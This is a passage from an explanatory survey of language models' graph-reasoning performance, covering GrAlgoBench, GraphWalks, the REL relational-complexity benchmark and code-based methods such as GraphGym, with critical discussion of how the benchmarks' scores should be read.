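The table shows majority accuracy, in per cent, on the three exploration tasks. The researchers tested the last three models only on the larger graphs.

| Model | 31–50 nodes | 51–80 nodes | 81–120 nodes | 121–160 nodes |
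|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69 | 51 | 21 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78 | 56 | 41 | 19 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 87 | 79 | 41 | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 96 | 89 | 52 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 46 | 37 |
| GPT-5 mini | – | – | 53 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | – | 69 | 50 |

Across all nine tasks, majority accuracy on graphs of 81–120 nodes ranged from 3% for Llama 3.3 70B to 58% for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, with DeepSeek-R1 second at 55%. Above 120 nodes, no model reached 50%. Best-of-eight accuracy was higher, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking found the right answer at least once in eight attempts for more than half of the largest problems.

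The exact figures should be read with some caution. DeepSeek-R1's majority and best-of-four scores on these tasks are identical, which would be surprising if the model gave four separate answers. The published tables are also inconsistent for gpt-oss-20B at 31–50 nodes. One table gives an average majority accuracy of 49%, while the task scores in another average 68%.

Almost every model did best on enumeration and worst on intuition. The researchers conclude that models are better at systematic checking than at quick judgements about a whole graph. But the form of the answers could explain much of this pattern. In GrAlgoBench, models give only the size of the largest clique, not its members, so they can be right without finding it. If the size is always 3, 4 or 5, eight random guesses among those sizes will include the right one 96% of the time. Qwen2.5-32B, a non-reasoning model, was right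 at least once in eight attempts on 80% of clique problems with graphs of 31–50 nodes, but its majority answer was right on only 26%.

The weight of a spanning tree is much harder to guess. In a graph with 140 nodes, it is the sum of 139 edge weights, and a single wrong edge usually changes the total. But misreading an edge far from the largest clique often doesn't change the answer. Low scores on the "intuition" tasks may therefore be partly due to how easily a single mistake makes the answer wrong.

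### How small errors add up

Larger graphs, like shuffled edge lists, give a model more chances to make a mistake. At the same illustrative rate of one error in 1,000 steps, its chance of answering correctly after n steps is 0.999ⁿ, or about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. This assumes that errors are independent and uncorrected, and that any error makes the answer wrong.

Counting the nodes within k steps of a given node can mean reading every edge from both ends. That takes about 37 reads for an average graph in GrAlgoBench's smallest size band and 816 for one in the largest. If a model got each read right 99.9% of the time and any mistake made the count wrong, its accuracy would fall from 96% to 44%. Accuracy can therefore fall steeply as graphs grow even if the model is equally reliable at each step.

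Small improvements in reliability at each step also let a model complete much longer tasks. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, its chance of getting every step right drops to one half after about 690 steps. Halving the error rate doubles this to about 1,390 steps. A model that fails on graphs with 100 nodes may therefore be only slightly less reliable at each step than one that succeeds.

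Real models don't follow this formula closely. Finding the diameter by searching from every node takes about 19,000 reads in an average graph with 51–80 nodes. If each read were 99.9% accurate, the chance of making no error would be almost zero. Yet Qwen3-32B had a majority accuracy of 23% on these problems and a best-of-eight accuracy of 90%. Models can correct mistakes, take shortcuts or guess, and many misread edges don't change the diameter. We therefore can't work out how reliable a model is at each step from its accuracy at different graph sizes.

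### What goes wrong in the working

The GrAlgoBench researchers looked at wrong answers and had OpenAI's o3-mini label the mistakes in them. Three postgraduate students checked some of the labels. For Qwen3-32B on the exploration tasks, the labels break down roughly as follows:

- Redundant text: 37.7%
- Mistakes in carrying out the algorithm, such as skipping a node or failing to update a list: 35.3%
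- Misremembering the graph, by adding or losing nodes or edges: about 21%
- Choosing an unsuitable algorithm: 5.5%

Repetition doesn't by itself make an answer wrong. When it is excluded, more than half of the remaining errors are mistakes in carrying out the algorithm and about a third are mistakes in recalling the graph, so the model usually had the right approach. Recall mistakes were more common in the non-reasoning versions of the models, where their share reached 42.6%.

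The researchers also examined how reasoning models check their own work. They split the reasoning at words such as "wait", "but" and "so", then used another model, Qwen2.5-72B, to identify the checks and judge whether each one correctly found an earlier error. In most cases, fewer than 30% of checks did so. The researchers conclude that frequent but ineffective checking is the main cause of "overthinking", meaning long reasoning that doesn't improve the answer. The models seldom continued for long after reaching a correct answer, which on average first appeared at least 88% of the way through the text.

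A success rate below 30% is weaker evidence against checking than it seems, because a check can't find an error in work that is already correct. Even if only one check in five caught a real mistake, checking could still be well worth the extra text. The share of existing mistakes that the checks catch would be a better measure, but the study doesn't report it.

### The same graph with a longer description

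A larger graph has a longer description and takes more work to search. To separate these effects, GrAlgoBench used 50 graphs with 80 nodes and 200 edges each, and changed only the length of the node names. This lengthened the average prompt from 4,000 tokens to 64,000. Changing the names is a kind of relabelling, so a correct algorithm would take the same steps each time.

Accuracy fell sharply as names got longer, even though the graph did not change. On the heaviest-triangle task, DeepSeek-R1's best-of-k accuracy fell from 100% with the shortest names to 22% with the longest, and gpt-oss-120B's fell from 68% to 10%.

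However, long names lengthen a model's working as well as the prompt. In the benchmark's usual layout, a prompt names each of the 80 nodes once and then gives both ends of 200 edges, which makes 480 names. In a 64,000-token prompt, each name must be about 130 tokens long. Writing out all the edges once would take more than 50,000 tokens, but the researchers limited each answer to 32,768. A model could invent short names for the nodes, but it would have to keep track of which name stood for which node.

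The test therefore shows that a longer description of the same graph can lower accuracy, but not that reading a long prompt is the main problem. A further test could keep the names short and put unrelated text between the edges, which would make the prompt just as long without lengthening the model's working.

A smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B also suggests that the way a graph is written matters more as graphs grow. The researchers compared four formats and concluded that the choice made little difference, which was true at 8–15 nodes, where every score was 100%. At 31–50 nodes, however, the model's best-of-k accuracy on spanning trees was 23.3% with an edge list or adjacency list and 53.3% with a table or with numbers in place of street names. Judging by the scores, each format was tested on only about 30 problems, so chance could explain part of the difference.

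### Recovering a graph from scattered statements

GrAlgoBench prompts list every edge. In *Can an LLM Induce a Graph?*, Yousuf, Khatri and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could work out the edges from ordinary text. They used short descriptions of people from two fictional exercises for training intelligence analysts. Some of the people were linked, for example by a shared activity or organisation, and two annotators had checked the links by hand. Each prompt mixed descriptions of linked and unrelated people, and the model had to find the links.

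The researchers measured errors with a score called memory drift:

memory drift = 1 − max(0, (2 × found − 0.5 × invented − missed) / (2 × true)).

Here "found", "invented" and "missed" are numbers of edges, and "true" is the number of edges the model should have found. Drift ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the worst possible score). If a model finds two of three edges and invents none, its drift is 1 − (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5.

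Drift began to rise sharply at about 2,000 tokens for GPT-4o, 2,500 for Gemini 2 and 1,800 for Llama 3, and before 1,000 for Mistral 7B. Current models accept far longer prompts than these. OpenAI's o1, the only reasoning model in the study, did no better than GPT-4o on short prompts and worse on prompts longer than 2,000 tokens. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step didn't help either.

The score exaggerates how completely the models failed. A model that finds only a third of the true edges and invents none gets the worst possible score, the same as a model that finds no true edges. The text separating the descriptions of two linked people describes other people, so a longer prompt can also mean more pairs to compare. Going from twenty people to forty raises the number of possible pairs from 190 to 780.

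In the study by Yousuf and colleagues, GPT-4o missed more edges as prompts grew longer but rarely invented them. Heyman and Zylberberg inferred the opposite for reasoning models on graph colouring, where invented edges seemed more common than forgotten ones. The colouring prompts state every edge, whereas GPT-4o had to judge whether two descriptions implied a link, so a cautious model would miss edges. Prompts with a higher density of links also had worse scores, even when they were short.

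All five models in this study are now old, and its results can't tell us how many links a current model would miss.

### GraphWalks, from 128,000 to a million tokens

GraphWalks, a set of problems from OpenAI, shows more clearly how newer models perform. Each prompt contains a long list of a graph's edges. The *GraphWalks benchmark* documentation describes two kinds of question. One asks for a node's parents, meaning the nodes with an edge pointing to it, and the other asks for the nodes that a breadth-first search reaches at exactly a given depth.

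The F1 score combines precision (the share of listed nodes that are right) with recall (the share of right nodes that the model lists):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In a ring of six nodes numbered 0 to 5, the nodes exactly two steps from node 0 are 2 and 4. If a model overlooks the edge 0-1, it will find only node 4. That answer has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.67, but GraphArena would count it as wrong. A model that makes a small mistake in every answer could therefore have an average F1 of 90% without getting any answer completely right.

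Scores on breadth-first search in prompts under 128,000 tokens rose quickly. AI Stats' page *Graphwalks Bfs (<128k)*, which tracks published results, lists 77.3% for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, 78.3% for GPT-5 in August and 94% for GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.4 scored 93% in March 2026, so there is little room for further gains at this length.

For longer prompts, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists 80.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.4% for GPT-5.5. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is misleading. OpenAI's July launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), gives separate results for two prompt lengths.

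| Model | F1 at 256,000 tokens | F1 at 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.7 | 77.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.7 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 81.3 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 76.9 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

The 80.0% for Mythos Preview is the average of its two scores, but the 45.4% for GPT-5.5 is only its score at a million tokens. GPT-5.5's average would be 59.6%, which narrows the gap from about 35 points to about 20.

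Every model did worse with the longer prompts, but some dropped much more than others. GPT-5.6 Luna beat GPT-5.6 Terra by more than four points at 256,000 tokens but trailed it by 20 at a million, so a good score at one length is weak evidence of a good score at the next. The prompts consist mostly of the graph, so longer prompts generally mean larger graphs, and these results can't separate the effect of prompt length from the effect of the extra work a larger graph requires.

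### The newest models

OpenAI's July table predates GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The two companies at the top of the table have also moved towards other long-context tests. Anthropic used GraphWalks for Claude Mythos 5, but the long-context sections of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 report ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program without seeing its source code. Anthropic chose ProgramBench because its tasks are close to practical work. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.6% on it, but this doesn't show how accurately the model would follow edges through a large graph.

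OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra reports only one long-context test, MRCR, which measures whether a model can find the right one of eight similar items in a long text. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

An improvement on MRCR may not carry over to GraphWalks. In earlier results, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same MRCR score at this length, 74.0% and 73.8%, but they scored 45.4% and 77.1% on GraphWalks breadth-first search at a million tokens. To search a graph, a model has to find items in a long text and also keep track of the nodes it has visited and those it has yet to visit.

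There is a little evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better at following links. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports much higher performance on tasks that take several sequential steps, even when the model can't write out its reasoning. One of these tasks is n-hop look-up, in which each answer leads to the next look-up, much like following a path through a graph. But a single path is far easier to keep track of than a search that branches at every node.

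### Which weaknesses have shrunk?

Models have improved most clearly on small graphs. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from early 2025, had a majority accuracy of 99% on GrAlgoBench's graphs of 8–15 nodes and 92% on those of 16–30 nodes. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved only 58.7% of GraphArena's large polynomial-time problems, though these are not directly comparable. Strong reasoning models now usually solve problems on graphs of up to 30 nodes, at least when a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

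Models have also improved at long searches. The best listed scores on breadth-first search under 128,000 tokens rose from below 80% to above 90% during 2025. At a million tokens, OpenAI's best score rose by almost 32 points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Larger graphs still cause errors even on tasks that are easy for an ordinary program. A program can find a minimum spanning tree by sorting the edges by weight and adding them one by one, skipping any that would close a loop. In a separate GrAlgoBench test, neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor GPT-5 mini solved any spanning-tree problems with 121–160 nodes when reasoning in words. At 81–120 nodes, their best-of-four scores were 16.6% and 3.3%. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. But even the two best models in OpenAI's July 2026 table lost 12 to 14 points on breadth-first search when the prompt grew from 256,000 tokens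 to a million.

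## Is relating many things at once a separate weakness from handling large inputs?

A larger graph gives a model more text to read and more steps to take. On some problems, it also forces the model to relate more things to one another in a single step. Psychologists call the number of things a solver must relate at once relational complexity. Fesser, Ektefaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* that high relational complexity is a separate weakness of language models. Their benchmark, REL, shows that the number of items in a problem can't explain all the failures. But its more complex problems usually also involve a harder search for the rule, more arithmetic or a longer answer, and these could explain much of the drop in accuracy.

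### Where the idea comes from

*Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) introduced the measure to describe the limits of human thinking. It defines a task's complexity as the number of interacting variables that a person must represent in parallel to perform the task's hardest step, using the least demanding strategy available. Choosing a restaurant relates two variables, money and restaurant, if the choice depends only on how much money you have. It relates three if the importance of the occasion changes how much the money matters, and four if hunger changes the effect of both.

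A task's complexity is different from the number of items in it. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but none of them is hard. Halford and colleagues estimate that adults can relate about four variables at once. For anything more complex, people split the task into steps or treat several variables as one, as a driver does when reading speed from a dial without thinking about distance and time.

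Halford and colleagues find a relation's real complexity by trying to split it into smaller relations and recombine them. Suppose John played tennis at the school, and John and Mark both played soccer at the park. These facts seem to relate three variables (person, game and place), but two lists hold all the information: who played which game, and where each game took place. Now suppose Mark also played soccer at the school. Recombining the two lists would wrongly suggest that John played soccer there too, so the relation really does have three variables.

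*Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence Together* describes a task that varies the complexity of a rule but not the size of the input. People look at three numbers and check whether they follow the rule. "All the same" has complexity 1, "ascending" has 2 and "all different" has 3. In earlier studies, people's accuracy fell as complexity rose. Input size can't explain this, because there were always three numbers.

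### Three matrix puzzles

Fesser and colleagues explain the measure with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people choose the missing cell of a grid. They describe three puzzles:

- **Complexity 1:** The missing cell has to match one shape, such as an upright triangle. The solver remembers that shape and looks for it among the candidates.
- **Complexity 2:** The shapes follow a rule along the rows or the columns, and either is enough. Two known cells in the row determine the third.
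- **Complexity 4:** The missing cell has to fit a row rule and a column rule at the same time, so it depends on two known cells in its row and two in its column.

The number of cells the answer depends on matters, not the size of the grid. The difficulty of each item is a third factor, which Fesser and colleagues call operand complexity. Adding two 20-digit numbers relates as many items as adding two one-digit numbers, but each number is harder to handle.

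REL's complexity values are not directly comparable with the human limit of four. Halford and colleagues count the result as a variable, so adding two numbers has complexity 3, whereas REL counts only the two inputs, giving 2.

### Number grids

REL covers algebra, biology and chemistry, and only some of its inputs are graphs. An evolutionary tree is a graph without loops, and a molecule is a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The algebra problems are grids of numbers, which test whether models can relate many things in general rather than whether they can read a graph.

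In each algebra problem, the model chooses the missing number from eight options, so guessing scores 12.5%. The first four rules in the table use square grids from 3×3 to 30×30, and the other three use three-dimensional grids. The scores are percentages averaged over all grid sizes and come from the project page, *Exploring relational reasoning capabilities in LLMs with REL*.

| Rule | Complexity according to REL | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
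|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each row repeats one number | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Each number is the one before it plus a fixed amount | 2 | 98.6 | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| Every row has the same numbers in a different order | Row length | 54.2 | 58.8 | 79.8 |
| The last number in a row is a sum of the others, with some subtracted | Row length | 16.8 | 23.6 | 28.0 |
| Each number is the sum of four earlier ones | 4 | 74.2 | 71.6 | 79.2 |
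| Each number is the sum of five earlier ones | 5 | 54.2 | 50.8 | 59.4 |
| Each number is the sum of its neighbours, ignoring multiples of 7 | 6 | 10.8 | 12.2 | 10.6 |

Comparing the second and third rules gives good evidence that input size alone doesn't explain the failures. On 30×30 grids, all three models scored at least 91% with the fixed-amount rule, but Claude and Gemini fell to about 12% with the reordering rule.

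### Is the complexity of a row sum really the length of the row?

A model can add up a row one number at a time, needing only the running total and the next number, so the task's complexity under REL is 2 however long the row is. Halford and colleagues make the same kind of argument in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, a reply to critics. Two critics had suggested that putting eight items in order requires relating eight things at once. Halford and colleagues answered that the load depends on the hardest single step, and that no step in this task relates more than three things.

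Fesser and colleagues themselves reason this way about one of their chemistry tasks. They give it a complexity of 2 even with 50 molecules, because the model can compare the molecules one by one with a formula held in memory. The reordering rule also allows a step-by-step method, in which the model takes each number from a complete row and checks whether the incomplete row contains it.

A better reason to think that long row sums are complex is that the prompts don't state the rule, so the model has to work out which columns to add and which to subtract. A 3×3 grid has 4 possible combinations of plus and minus, a 9×9 grid has 256, and a 30×30 grid has about 537 million. A model could solve a set of equations instead of trying every combination, but each equation involves the whole row. The signs have to fit together, which is closer to what Halford and colleagues mean by interacting variables.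 But then the difficulty is in discovering the rule, and larger grids also require more arithmetic.

The paper gives the neighbour rule's complexity as 6, but the construction in the appendix uses only four neighbours: the cells above, below, left and right in the same slice, wrapping round at the edges. In a slice with the rows 1 4 5, 2 5 6 and 4 0 1, the neighbours of the central 5 are 4, 2, 6 and 0, which add up to 12, or 5 after subtracting 7.

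A 3×3 slice has a shorter method, because the three numbers on its diagonal always add up to a multiple of 7. Here, the diagonal is 1, 5 and 1, so the two 1s are enough to find the 5. This works because, with wrapping, a cell's neighbours are the other two cells in its row and the other two in its column. Ignoring multiples of 7, three times a cell therefore equals its row total plus its column total. Adding this up over a row shows that the slice's total is a multiple of 7, and adding it up over the diagonal then shows the same for the diagonal's total.

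If complexity is the smallest number of things a solver must relate, these slices have a complexity of at most 2, yet no model did better than guessing on them. The obstacle is probably finding the rule, since the prompt doesn't mention neighbours, wrapping or the number 7.

Two other results suggest that finding the rule is a large part of the difficulty. With the four-number and five-number sums, all three models did better on larger grids, which contain more examples of the rule. Scores on the four-number sum rose from 56–64% to 77–87%. With the reordering rule, Claude often switched between possible rules until it ran out of tokens. When it settled on a rule, the rule was usually right, and Claude then almost always found the missing number.

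The size of the numbers matters too. With five-digit numbers, GPT-5.2 scored 91% on the reordering rule in 9×9 grids but only 25% on row sums in 3×3 grids, even though the first task is three times as complex by REL's count.

### Species on an evolutionary tree

The main biology task gives a model the DNA sequences of a group of species, usually 50, and a tree showing how they are related. Fesser and colleagues pasted the same stretch of DNA into the sequences of several species that were not close relatives. The model has to say whether distant relatives share such a stretch and name every species that has it. One missing or extra name makes the answer wrong. They define complexity as the number of species that share the stretch.

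The second column of the table gives the three models' average accuracy. The third gives the accuracy a model would have if its chance of handling each species correctly were always 77%, independently of the other species. That rate matches the result for four species.

| Species sharing the stretch | Average accuracy (%) | Expected with a constant 77% per species (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35 | 35 |
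| 5 | 34 | 27 |
| 10 | 13 | 7 |
| 15 | 6 | 2 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.1 |

A longer list of names gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and the models' accuracy fell more slowly than a constant error rate would predict. The steep fall therefore doesn't require any special difficulty in relating many species. Scoring the share of species that a model named correctly would separate the two explanations better. Fesser and colleagues noticed that Gemini often found only part of the group.

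Accuracy also rose from about 15% with two species to 35% with four before it fell, although the abstract describes a steady decline. The two-species problems may have been unusually hard because the researchers used two species by default when they varied other settings, and in some of those problems the shared stretch was only three letters long.

To check other explanations, Fesser and colleagues used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor contributes to a result. For Claude, the number of species accounted for 24% of the variation in results that the regression could explain. The share was 32% for Gemini and 44% for GPT-5.2. The next most important factor accounted for 7%, 17% and 6%, respectively.

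The regression also can't separate complexity from answer length, since both are measured by the number of species. The difficulty of each item can cause an equally complete failure. When the shared stretch made up less than 5% of the sequence, Gemini scored 2.6%, GPT-5.2 0.8% and Claude 0%.

Fesser and colleagues also tried a prompt that split the task into steps: find matching stretches, check which species share them consistently, then look at the tree. Accuracy rose from 45% to 65% with 4 species, from 15% to 25% with 10 and from 5% to 10% with 20, but stayed at 5% with 25. They conclude that models fail because they cannot keep track of many species in parallel, not because they lack a suitable procedure. However, the gains at 10 and 20 species are large relative to the original scores. Every score is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 problems per level, so the difference between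 5% and 10% may be a single problem.

GPT-5.2 tended to pick species with higher numbers even when the evidence didn't support them. This resembles a mistake in the colouring experiments, where models most often invented the edge between the last two nodes. Renumbering the species would show whether GPT-5.2's answers depend on the labels.

### Molecules

The chemistry tasks represent each molecule as a SMILES string, which encodes the molecular graph as a line of text. For example, CCCC is butane, a chain of four carbon atoms, and CC(C)C is isobutane, in which three carbon atoms are each bonded to a fourth. Both molecules have the formula C₄H₁₀, but their atoms are connected differently, so their graphs are not isomorphic. Chemists call such molecules constitutional isomers.

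The first task is to determine whether all the molecules in a list have the same formula. The second is to find the largest connected structure that all the listed molecules share, much like GraphArena's common-subgraph task. The third is to complete a partial list of the isomers with a given formula, with 29 missing on average. Fesser and colleagues give the first two tasks a complexity of 2 and say that the complexity of the third grows with the number of isomers.

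| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Average in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same formula? | 70.7 | 75.7 | 50.1 | 65.7 |
| Largest shared structure | 40.1 | 37.8 | 36.1 | 38.1 |
| Missing isomers | 30.2 | 34.6 | 12.8 | 26.0 |

The first task gives the clearest evidence that adding items does not always make a problem harder. Average accuracy rose from 56% with 5 molecules to 71% with 50. The whole improvement came from Claude and Gemini; GPT-5.2 stayed at about 50% for every list length. It may have been guessing, or giving the same answer each time.

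The fall from one task to the next is much weaker evidence about complexity. *Falsification logbook* (2026), an automated check of the paper's arithmetic, points out that about 70% of the fall between the first and third tasks happens between the first and second, which have the same complexity. Fesser and colleagues explain that part of the fall by saying that comparing structures is harder than counting atoms.

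The three scores also measure different things. The first is the share of correct yes-or-no answers. The second gives half a point if the model's structure is part of the correct one, and another half if the correct structure is part of the model's. By that formula, a program that always answered with a single carbon atom would score about 50%, more than any of the three models scored. The third is the share of missing isomers that the model found.

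In the third task, the model found 30.0% of the missing isomers when it saw 5 isomers, but only 21.2% when it saw 50. The drop can't be explained by a need for longer answers, because the lists of 50 had fewer missing isomers on average (26, compared with 36). But the whole family was also larger, with about 76 isomers instead of 41. If a model could generate the same number of isomers in both cases, they would make up a smaller share of the larger family.

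### More thinking, single-letter answers and later models

Fesser and colleagues argue that extra thinking doesn't remove the problem. They raised the thinking limit from 4,096 tokens to 16,384 for two of the algebra rules. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 64.8% to 68.0% on the smallest grids with the four-number sum, and from 15.2% to 17.6% on 9×9 row sums. Each group had 125 puzzles, so the model solved four more in the first and three more in the second. On the chemistry tasks, the average change was 0.4%.

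A limit of 16,384 tokens is half of what GrAlgoBench allowed for its graph problems, and Claude's unfinished searches show that the limit could matter. Fesser and colleagues also acknowledge that limits on context length made some replies invalid. In this test, a moderate increase in thinking helped little, but a much larger one might help more.

The objection about long answers doesn't apply to a second biology task, because the model replies with a single letter. It is given a table of a protein's measured fitness for every combination of a few mutations, and chooses the best explanation of how the mutations affect one another. Fesser and colleagues count each mutation as one unit of complexity. GPT-5.2 scored 76–83% with two mutations, 16–35% with three, 40–47% with four, 13–16% with five and 7–12% with six, depending on the protein data.

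This looks like a real decline that doesn't come from the length of the answer. But the table doubles with each added mutation, from 4 rows to 64, so the model also has more data to combine. The rise at four mutations also doesn't fit a steady effect of complexity. With five or six mutations, GPT-5.2 scored well below the 25% expected from guessing, so something in the options seems to have led it towards wrong answers.

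The only later model with published REL results is GPT-5.4, which Fesser and colleagues tested on two chemistry tasks. It found 9.4% of the missing isomers, even with chemistry software, although more of the molecules it listed were correct than with GPT-5.2. There appear to be no REL scores for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

### Chains of relations

Other researchers have tested relations that a model can follow one after another. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used problems with only two steps. For example, if John has an apple and Mary has a dog, a model should complete "Mary has a kind of" with "animal". GPT-4 averaged 71.5% over 384 kinds of task.

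Accuracy depended greatly on which relations the problem used. In the hardest tasks, both steps needed outside knowledge and the sentence contained a "not". In one such problem, a biro belongs to Frida Kahlo and a telephone to Meryl Streep, and the task is to name the kind of thing the artist does not have. This requires knowledge that Kahlo was the artist and that a telephone is for communicating. GPT-4 scored below 40% on these tasks, although they had only two steps. Low scores on relational problems can therefore come from the difficulty of each relation rather than the number of things to relate.

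High scores can also be misleading. Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025) warn in *Benchmarking Systematic Relational Reasoning with Large Language and Reasoning Models* that language models often rely on shortcuts, which stop working on unfamiliar examples.

Qin, Cohen and Reddy reported better results on chains of two relations in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (October 2026), and also examined how models store them. They tested 11 open-weight models, with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters, on family trees, orderings such as age, and two other types of relation. A typical prompt states that Beth is Alice's daughter and Carol is Beth's daughter, and the model has to infer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter.

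On these very small graphs, most models with more than about ten billion parameters answered reliably in most settings without writing out any reasoning. They still did so when the researchers replaced the names with random three-letter strings.

To see how the models did this, Qin and colleagues took part of a model's internal state as it read one prompt and inserted it into the model's state as it read another. In one experiment, they replaced the part for the first "Beth" in the prompt about Alice, Beth and Carol with the part for "Eve" from a prompt about Daisy, Eve and Fiona. The model then answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. It had stored the shape of the family separately from the names, so a new name could take Beth's place.

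A second experiment tested when the model combines the two relations. In the other prompt, Beth was now Alice's mother, so Carol would be Alice's sister. Qin and colleagues inserted only the part of the state covering Beth's relation to Carol. If the model had already worked out Carol's place in the whole family while reading, it should now have treated Carol as Alice's sister. In most cases, it still treated her as Alice's granddaughter. The model had mainly stored separate links between pairs of people and combined them when it had to answer. Qin and colleagues can't yet explain the exceptions, which were mostly in family trees.

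Storing pairs of links suits problems that a model can solve by following one link at a time. It may suit REL's harder problems less well, if they do require many values at once. But no prompt in these experiments had more than three entities, so the results don't show whether storing relations this way would still work with twenty.

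## Do code, tools or special training remove the failures?

Having the model write code removes most failures on standard graph problems, as long as a program reads the edges so the model doesn't have to copy them. Tools that reveal a graph piece by piece help less. Training can raise scores a lot, but the gains often shrink when the wording or the task changes. Some methods guarantee that a model answers consistently, though its answers can still be wrong.

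### What a program takes over

A model that works in words has to carry out every step of a search itself. In code mode, it writes a program and a computer runs the steps. The program can call a library such as NetworkX, whose shortest-path routine never omits a node or edge by mistake. Renaming the nodes doesn't change the distance it finds.

The remaining errors come from the model, which may misunderstand the task, write faulty code or pass the wrong edges to the routine. If it drops the edge 0-3 from the ring of four nodes, the routine will correctly report that nodes 0 and 3 are three steps apart in the graph it received, although they are one step apart in the prompt's graph. On NP-complete problems, an exact program may also run out of time.

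### Text and code on the same tasks

*Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, August 2026) introduced GraphGym, a benchmark of 202 tasks, each posed in both text and code modes. The researchers started with 40 classical problems, such as shortest path, and 60 exercises from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. A language model then combined up to four of these into one task, for instance by making one step depend on the result of another. The graphs have 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 nodes, and each task is worded both in graph terms and as a real-world story.

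The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over six model families. In the last row, the prompt gives only the location of a file, and the model's program loads the graph from that file.

| Mode | 10 nodes | 100 nodes | 1,000 nodes | 10,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66.7 | 38.8 | 19.8 | 10.4 |
| Code, graph in the prompt | 77.9 | 52.3 | 23.1 | 14.2 |
| Code, graph in a file | 77.7 | 74.3 | 71.4 | 46.3 |

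Code leads text by only about 11 percentage points on graphs with 10 nodes. On graphs with 1,000 nodes, it leads by more than 50 points, but only if the graph is in a file. In text mode, as graphs grew from 10 to 10,000 nodes, Qwen2.5-72B's score fell from 31.7% to 0.5%, and OpenAI's o4-mini's fell from 83.5% to 20.2%.

Code does very badly when the graph is in the prompt, and the long prompt itself probably made the programs worse. Copying errors can't explain the low scores, because the researchers took only the solving function from each model's program and ran it on a correct copy of the graph. Some prompts were also too long for many models, since a limit of 128,000 tokens fits only about 6,000 to 7,000 nodes even when the graph has few edges.

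Copying errors add to these failures. When the models also had to extract the graph from the prompt, they got it right only 54.5% of the time on average, and the share of correct answers fell from 39.0% to 24.5%. With the graph in a file, the corresponding average was 63.1%. Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues attribute the drop at 10,000 nodes in file mode mainly to programs that ran out of time or memory.

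Combining tasks lowered accuracy in every mode. The paper reports an average loss of about 20 points when four tasks were combined. Its detailed results show losses of 21.2 points for code with a file, 17.0 for code with the graph in the prompt and 14.5 for text. Text lost the fewest points only because its scores started low. It lost 37% of its single-task accuracy, compared with 29% for code with a file. Presenting a task as a story lowered accuracy by less than 4 points on average.

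Code written by a language model can also be wrong when the model isn't given a graph. For GraphGym, a language model wrote the reference programs that compute the correct answers, working from a description of the task and the data format. When people tested these programs, about 20% contained errors and needed correction.

### Problems that no library routine solves

Code succeeds partly because models can use ready-made routines. In GraphGym, strong models reached 97.8% on classical tasks with 10 nodes but only 72.5–85.0% on LeetCode tasks of the same size.

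The GraphAlgorithm benchmark tests this more directly, using 239 problems that Hu and colleagues collected from four programming-contest websites, with 3,041 test cases. Most of the problems need a new algorithm or a variation on a known one. GPT-4o-mini solved 14.3% of the test cases in words. GCoder and GraphTeam, two earlier systems that write code around library routines, both scored below 9%. Hu and colleagues' own reason-then-code method, also using GPT-4o-mini, scored 33.7%.

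Their method has four steps:

1. The model rewrites the problem without its data and specifies the form of the input and output.
2. It writes a short program that uses search patterns to pull the edges out of the original text.
3. It designs an algorithm and describes it in outline.
4. It turns the outline into code.

The model writes a program and never copies the edges one by one, so a longer list doesn't increase its chances of miscopying one. The same program also works for the same kind of question on any other graph.

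The same method scored above 95% on GraphArena. The contest problems were much harder because the model had to work out what the program should do. Using a stronger reasoning model, o3-mini or DeepSeek-R1, for the design step alone raised the score further, which supports this explanation. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so its 33.7% score is weak evidence of how well current models would do.

### Programs that run but give wrong answers

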